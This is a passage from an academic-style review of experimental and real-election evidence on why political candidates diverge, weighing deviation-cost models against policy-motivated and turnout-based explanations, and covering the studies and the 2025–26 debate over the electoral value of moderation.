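In an older experiment, *Incomplete Information and Ideological Explanations of Platform Divergence* (Morton 1993) found a more systematic departure from the theory. The candidates had policy preferences and were unsure what voters wanted. They took significantly different positions, as predicted, but on average stood closer together than the theory predicts. Morton suggests that people value winning apart from the money they expect to earn. Drouvelis and colleagues cite Morton's estimate that the candidates put a weight of about 32% on winning and 68% on the resulting policy.

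A candidate who values winning for its own sake acts as if the office rent were higher, and moves inward by half of that extra value. The York data show little of this effect. In the three treatments where the predicted positions are on opposite sides of the centre, the gap between the final averages was at most 1.5 steps narrower than predicted. If both candidates valued winning for its own sake equally, it was worth no more than about 1.5 steps to each.

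The two experiments need not contradict each other. York's candidates already received a payment for winning, and they had the calculator and 60 elections to correct their mistakes. A desire to win may matter more when people can't see what it costs them.

In an experiment by Woon (2018), candidates with policy preferences diverged substantially even though the standard equilibrium puts both at the median. Woon attributes this to candidates who do not expect their opponents to play the equilibrium. For example, if the median is known to be 50 and L expects R to stand at 70, L can win from any position between 30 and 70 and prefers one just above 30.

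The first York elections were similar. In the opening round of treatment 1, L players stood at 35 on average and R players at 62. L's best position against an opponent at 62 was 43, so a candidate who correctly expected the opponent to choose poorly had good reason not to choose 50. As the opponents improved, the best replies moved toward the centre. Real candidates rarely face the same opponent 60 times, so Woon's result may be the better guide to a single campaign.

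Woon also added primaries, which hardly changed the candidates' average positions. Primary voters rejected candidates who were too extreme or too moderate, so the nominees became more alike but not more extreme. This is some evidence against the claim that primaries generally push parties outward, but it does not rule out Welch's primary trap, which depends on how the voters are distributed.

### Changing the electorate or charging for a move

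The York voters were evenly spread in every treatment, so the experiment tests the effect of uncertainty about the median but not of the electorate's shape. *The Effect of Candidate Quality on Electoral Equilibrium* (Aragones and Palfrey, 2004) comes closest to testing a changed electorate. One candidate has a quality advantage that all voters value. The better candidate wants to copy the weaker one's position, since voters then choose on quality, and the weaker candidate has to be unpredictable to avoid being copied. The equilibrium is therefore mixed, with the better candidate closer to the centre on average.

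The laboratory results strongly supported this prediction, and also the prediction that positions change with uncertainty about the median. Drouvelis and colleagues describe both candidates returning to the centre as the voters become more spread out. In the York experiment, more uncertainty moved the candidates further apart, because they cared about policy and a less predictable election gave them more reason to keep a platform they liked.

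None of these experiments tests a deviation cost like Wang's. A York candidate who proposed a moderate site and lost was not charged for the proposal, because candidates' earnings depended only on where the post office was built. To test Wang's model, an experimenter would have to pay candidates for votes and charge them for the distance between their platform and their base, whether they won or lost.

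Such an experiment could separate the two theories by moving the voters. It could use the normally distributed electorate from earlier, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, and shift its mean from 50 to 65. Candidates with the payoffs of York's treatment 2 should then move from 40 and 60 to 55 and 75. In Wang's model, with bases at 15 and 85 and the earlier cost weight of 0.6, the candidates should move from 32 and 68 to 29 and 71. Wang's predicted shift of three steps might be too small to distinguish from noise, but it would be easy to see whether L had moved 15 steps to the right.

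## Evidence from real parties and elections

No laboratory experiment has penalized candidates for leaving their base, so evidence on that penalty has to come from real elections, where researchers infer positions from roll-call votes, donations, surveys and manifestos. This research clearly shows that parties take different positions. It is much less clear how much a party loses by moderating, and whether rival parties move in the same direction or in opposite directions when public opinion shifts.

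### Candidates stay close to their parties

Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001), in *Candidate Positioning in U.S. House Elections*, compared candidates who ran against each other in the same district. For 1996 they had both candidates' answers to a policy questionnaire, and they used roll-call votes to extend the comparison back to 1874. Candidates mostly took the position of their national party and moderated only a little to suit the district. They adapted to their districts more between the 1940s and the 1970s, then less again. The main weaknesses are that candidates could decline to answer the questionnaire and that roll-call votes exist only for people who have served in Congress.

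In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) asked whether candidates moderate because they need votes. They studied close House elections from 1946 to 1995, in which the winner was decided almost by chance. The party that barely wins a seat has the advantage of incumbency in the next election. If candidates moderate only as much as they have to, a Democratic advantage should move both candidates to the left.

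Lee and colleagues measured positions using the ratings of Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores members of Congress from 0 to 100. In 915 close races, a Democratic win raised the score of the district's representative after the next election by 21.2 points. A win also raised the party's chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from similar districts. Multiplying these two figures gives 22.8 points, so the Democrats' greater chance of winning again accounts for the whole rise, and none of it needs to be explained by a change in the candidates' own positions. Two other measures of roll-call voting gave the same result.

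Lee and colleagues conclude that voters choose between two fixed policies, because candidates cannot credibly promise to moderate. The finding also contradicts the simplest model of policy-motivated parties. In that model, with linear losses and equal office rents, both candidates would move toward the stronger party's side until each again had an even chance of winning. Holding the seat would therefore give a party no lasting advantage in elections.

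Wang's model can explain the result without a credibility problem. In that model, an advantage at the polls shifts the point at which voters are indifferent between the candidates, and it affects the candidates' positions only by changing the density of voters at that point. If the electorate is symmetric around the midpoint between the two parties' bases, that density is the same whichever party has the advantage, so the candidates take the same positions in both cases.

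Button (2018), in *A Replication of "Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?"*, extended the data to 2012, applied newer statistical methods and found the same result. A separate study with the same main title, *Do voters affect or elect policies?*, finds similar results for the Senate but disputes what they mean. Junior members prefer to vote more extremely. A Democrat who captures a Republican seat is a newcomer, while the winner of a Democratic seat is often a senior incumbent, so the newcomer's preference for extreme votes can hide the moderating effect of a weaker electoral position. Senators also moderate before they face re-election, which is hard to explain if voters have no influence on them.

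Newer studies compare legislators directly with their voters. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* cites Bafumi and Herron's finding that members of Congress tend to be more extreme than their constituents. *Candidate positioning and responsiveness to constituent opinion* uses surveys to measure opinion in each House district. Its results are evidence against the idea that candidates diverge because of voters' preferences or the position of primary voters. The results are potentially consistent with candidates caring about policy or needing resources, either of which would make it costly to leave the base.

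### Senators who change position

DeBacker (2008), in *Flip-Flopping*, estimated the cost of changing position from the ADA scores of 357 US senators between 1947 and 1999. The average senator's score changed by 6.6 points from one six-year term to the next, and changes of 20 points or more were rare. DeBacker used the average score of a state's House members to represent its voters.

In DeBacker's model, senators want only to stay in office, and voters penalize them for departing from their own record. The table shows how well different forms of this penalty reproduce the data. A lower misfit is better.

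| Penalty for a change | Misfit | Changes of 20 points or more | Correlation between senators and voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,055 | 17.3% | 1.00 |
| Proportional to the change | 22 | 1.5% | 0.56 |
| Square of the change | 58 | 0.0% | 0.55 |
| The same for any change | 78 | 4.8% | 0.37 |
| Actual data | – | 1.9% | 0.54 |

A proportional penalty fits best. Under it, a change of average size hurts a senator as much as standing about 9 points away from the voters instead of exactly where they are. The equivalent distance is usually smaller, because voters' dislike of distance grows with its square in the model. For a senator who is already 20 points away, the same penalty is equivalent to only about 2 more points.

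The published article, *Flip-Flopping* (DeBacker 2015), also reports a significant electoral penalty for changing position. In a simpler comparison in the working paper, a 10-point change is associated with a loss of between 1.1 and 3.7 percent of the vote, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no loss.

The model is almost certain to yield a cost of changing position, because its senators have no policy views and no party leaders to obey. Without that cost, they would match their voters perfectly. Anything else that keeps senators apart from voters, including errors in measuring the voters' position, is therefore counted as part of the cost.

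Some of the measured changes are probably noise as well. Senators who move one way in one term tend to move back slightly in the next (the correlation between successive changes is −0.11). None of the models with a penalty reproduces this pattern, but measurement error would. If senators never moved and their scores changed only because of random error, the correlation would be −0.5.

DeBacker's penalty also differs from Wang's because it depends on a senator's past record instead of a fixed base. A senator who moves and then stays put is penalized only once. If the penalty is the square of the change, making the same move in ten equal steps reduces the total penalty to a tenth. Such a penalty slows a party's move toward the median voter but doesn't necessarily stop it.

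### Extreme nominees and the base

If base voters stay home when their party moderates, an extreme nominee should bring them out. Hall and Thompson (2018), in *Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?*, tested this prediction in US House elections from 2006 to 2014. They compared districts where the more extreme of two candidates barely won the primary with districts where the more moderate one did. They counted a candidate as extreme if the candidate's donors also gave to far-left or far-right members of Congress.

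The original estimates were large and in the opposite direction. An extreme nominee reduced the party's vote share by 7 to 14 percentage points and lowered its supporters' share of turnout, apparently by mobilizing the other party's base.

Hall and Thompson offered an explanation that applies if voters mind a candidate's move away from them more when the candidate is already far away. Suppose a party on the right nominates someone at 0.6 instead of 0.4, and each voter's loss is the square of their distance from the candidate. A supporter at 0.8 gains 0.12, while an opponent at −0.8 loses 0.52. The opponent therefore has much more reason to turn out.

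*Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'* (Hall and Thompson 2025) reports that the result did not hold after correction for a flaw in the comparison, which the political scientist Adam Bonica had pointed out. In districts where the extreme candidate barely won, the party's vote in the previous presidential election had already been 6 to 12 points lower. Adjusting for this and for the election year reduces the estimated loss of votes to between 0 and 3 points and the estimated loss in turnout share to 1 or 2 points. Most of these estimates are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

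Hall and Thompson now advise against relying on the 2006–2014 evidence. In a larger sample from 1980 to 2012, a party with an extreme nominee does about 4 or 5 points worse, and there is no sign of a similar imbalance before 2006. They warn that even this sample contains few close primaries and that the method cannot show whether the penalty has changed in recent years.

Neither the original nor the corrected estimates show that an extreme nominee increases turnout among the party's own base. This is some evidence against a large penalty from abstention in House elections, but the corrected estimates do not rule out a small one.

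A candidate may also lose the nomination for being moderate. Hall and Snyder (2015), in *Candidate Ideology and Electoral Success*, studied House races without an incumbent between 1980 and 2010. In primaries, more extreme candidates received more votes and were more likely to win, but the differences were small. Two studies that Welch cites find that direct primaries have little effect on polarization or even reduce it.

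### The dispute over what moderation gains

In 2025 and 2026, American political scientists and election analysts publicly debated how many votes a moderate candidate gains. In *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion*, Bonica, Rhee and Studen (2025) used 3.4 million precinct observations from 2016 to 2022 to compare different races on the same ballot in the same precinct, so the same people were voting in each race. Bonica said that moderation affects vote shares, "but not by much". Because the design holds turnout fixed, it cannot detect base voters who stay home.

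Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) reviews other new estimates. A candidate who is more moderate by one standard deviation, a typical difference between candidates, gains 1.56 percentage points of the vote. After close primaries, the more extreme nominee loses 2 to 5 points, depending on how extremism is measured. The effect has declined over time.

Strength In Numbers (2026) reports an experiment in which moderation gained a candidate only one to two points of margin, or half a point to one point of vote share in a two-party race, even though every voter had complete information about the candidates. The effect in a real campaign is probably half as large or smaller.

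Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) replies to Bonica with eight years of congressional results. Split Ticket, a group of election analysts, compares each candidate's result with the one expected from the seat's partisanship, incumbency, demographics and money. The centrist advocacy group Third Way cites these scores in *Moderates Win Tough Seats*. From 2018 to 2024, the Blue Dogs, a caucus of moderate Democrats, did 3.9 points better than expected and 4.5 points better than progressives. The New Democrats, a less conservative caucus, did only one point better than progressives.

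Selection may explain part of the Blue Dog figure. A Democrat who holds a difficult seat has usually already won there, while weaker candidates with the same views have lost and left Congress. The caucus's advantage therefore reflects its members' personal strengths as well as their moderation.

The New York Times found that candidates backed by moderate political action committees did slightly better. *The New York Times' "Moderation Advantage" Is a Statistical Illusion*, published in Bonica's newsletter, argues that these candidates were more likely to be well-funded incumbents, and that the advantage disappears after controlling for this. The Argument then repeated the analysis with Split Ticket's scores, this time comparing candidates backed by moderate committees with those backed by progressive or far-right ones, and still found an advantage for the moderates.

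The two sides disagree more about how much the numbers matter than about the numbers themselves, except that Bonica finds no advantage in the Times data. A two-point advantage is too small to change the result in most districts, but it can decide a close race.

All these comparisons concern individual candidates, who share their party's reputation. Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake* reports the commentator Matthew Yglesias's argument that Democrats would gain more if the whole party moved to the centre, because moderate candidates would no longer have to answer for its more extreme positions. Comparing candidates within one party cannot test this argument, which is more relevant to Wang's model because the whole party moves in that model.

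In theory, if losing base votes were the only drawback of moderation, a party at its best position would have no votes to gain from another small step toward the center. Even a small gain from moderating therefore suggests that candidates are giving up votes for some other reason, such as their own policy views, pressure from activists or a mistaken belief about what voters want.

In Wang's model with quadratic costs, a party that gains half as many votes from each step toward the center moves half as far from its base. If moderation now wins as few votes as Bonica and colleagues find, even a weak deviation cost could keep parties close to their bases.

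### When public opinion shifts

When the electorate moves right, the two parties in Wang's model move in opposite directions if their bases stay put, while policy-motivated parties both move right. Adams, Clark, Ezrow and Glasgow (2004), in *Understanding Change and Stability in Party Ideologies*, provide some evidence on how parties respond to such shifts, from eight West European countries between 1976 and 1998. They took party positions from election manifestos and voters' positions from surveys. Parties followed public opinion only when it was clearly moving away from them. For example, a left-wing party would follow voters who moved right, but a right-wing party would not.

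The left party moves right, contrary to Wang's prediction, and the right party does not follow, contrary to the other prediction. Wang's model could reproduce this pattern if only the disadvantaged party's base moved with the voters. In the earlier example with k = 0.6 and bases at ∓0.7, if the voters' mean and L's base both move right by 0.1, L moves right by about 0.1 and R hardly moves. But the model does not explain why only one base would move with the voters.

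The Senate data show very little response in either direction. In DeBacker's sample, the correlation between changes in the position of a state's voters and changes in the positions of its senators is only 0.06.

### Fewer voters in the centre

The evidence on the gap between parties fits the theory better. *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* describes a study by Dreyer and Bauer of eleven West European countries from 1977 to 2016, which found that parties took more extreme positions as their electorates polarized. This response weakened as turnout rose.

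Several models predict that parties move apart when voters leave the centre, but Wang's reverses the effect of turnout. In that model, when turnout is low, each voter who leaves the centre takes away less than a full vote, so the parties should respond less. With bases at ∓0.7 and k = 0.6, if voters shift from one broad peak to two camps centred on ∓0.5, each party moves outward by 0.24 when everyone votes and by 0.12 when only half of the people at every point vote.

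Dreyer and Bauer's finding therefore favours models in which abstention depends on the platforms. It is not conclusive, because the gap in Wolf and Meir's model depends on how strongly turnout responds to the platforms, and a low turnout rate does not measure that. Most of the countries also have more than two important parties, so a party that moves outward may be reacting to a rival on its own side.

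Wolf and Meir also cite Al Yussef, who finds that votes in Dutch municipalities are more polarized where turnout is lower. This would happen if centrist voters were more likely than others to stay home. The study compares votes across municipalities, so it supports an assumption about voters more than a prediction about party positions.

Adams, Merrill and Grofman fitted a model with abstention to surveys from the US presidential elections of 1980, 1984, 1988, 1996 and 2000. Wolf and Meir report that, in this model, the major-party candidates had an incentive to diverge in all five elections, and the equilibrium gap was wider when the two parties' supporters were further apart. This links the parties' equilibrium positions to their bases, as the theory would suggest. However, these results are calculations of what the candidates had reason to do, and they depend on the estimated turnout model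 being right.

### Why the data rarely settle the question

A party's base usually moves with the voters, and in Wang's model even a small movement of the bases can reverse L's response to a shift in opinion. Researchers who see both parties follow opinion therefore cannot reject the model unless they have also measured the bases accurately, but surveys of party members and activists are much rarer than surveys of voters.

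A finding of almost no party movement is equally hard to interpret, because it could result from fixed bases or from poor data. If the voters' mean moves from 0 to 0.1 and the bases do not move, Wang's parties each move outward by less than 0.01, whereas policy-motivated parties with linear losses move by 0.1. Random error in measured opinion also pulls the estimated response toward zero.

Measures of party positions also have large errors. The ADA scores rest on 20 votes a year, so DeBacker averages them over a whole term. Researchers can use donations to place candidates who have never served in Congress, but Hall and Thompson's donation scores correlate with roll-call scores at only 0.61 among Democrats and 0.53 among Republicans. They therefore account for about 37% and 28% of the variance in roll-call scores within each party. Some of the mismatch may not be error, since donors may know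 things about a candidate that roll-call votes do not reveal.

Parties also influence voters' views. Welch cites research by Abramowitz showing that, among Americans who turn out to vote, the correlation between ideology and party identification rose from 0.47 in 1972 to 0.77 in 2004. People may have switched to the party that shared their views, or they may have adopted the views of the party they already supported. In the second case, a party that moves outward takes part of its base with it. A researcher who then finds extreme parties alongside polarized voters could easily mistake the voters' polarization for the cause of the parties' positions rather than a result of them.

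Redistricting might offer a cleaner test, because new boundaries can change a district's voters at once while the national parties and the incumbent's record stay the same. If the new district is further to the right, researchers could check whether both parties' candidates move right or the Democrat moves left. They would need the positions of losing candidates as well as winners, and would have to allow for the local activists and primary voters the new boundaries bring in.
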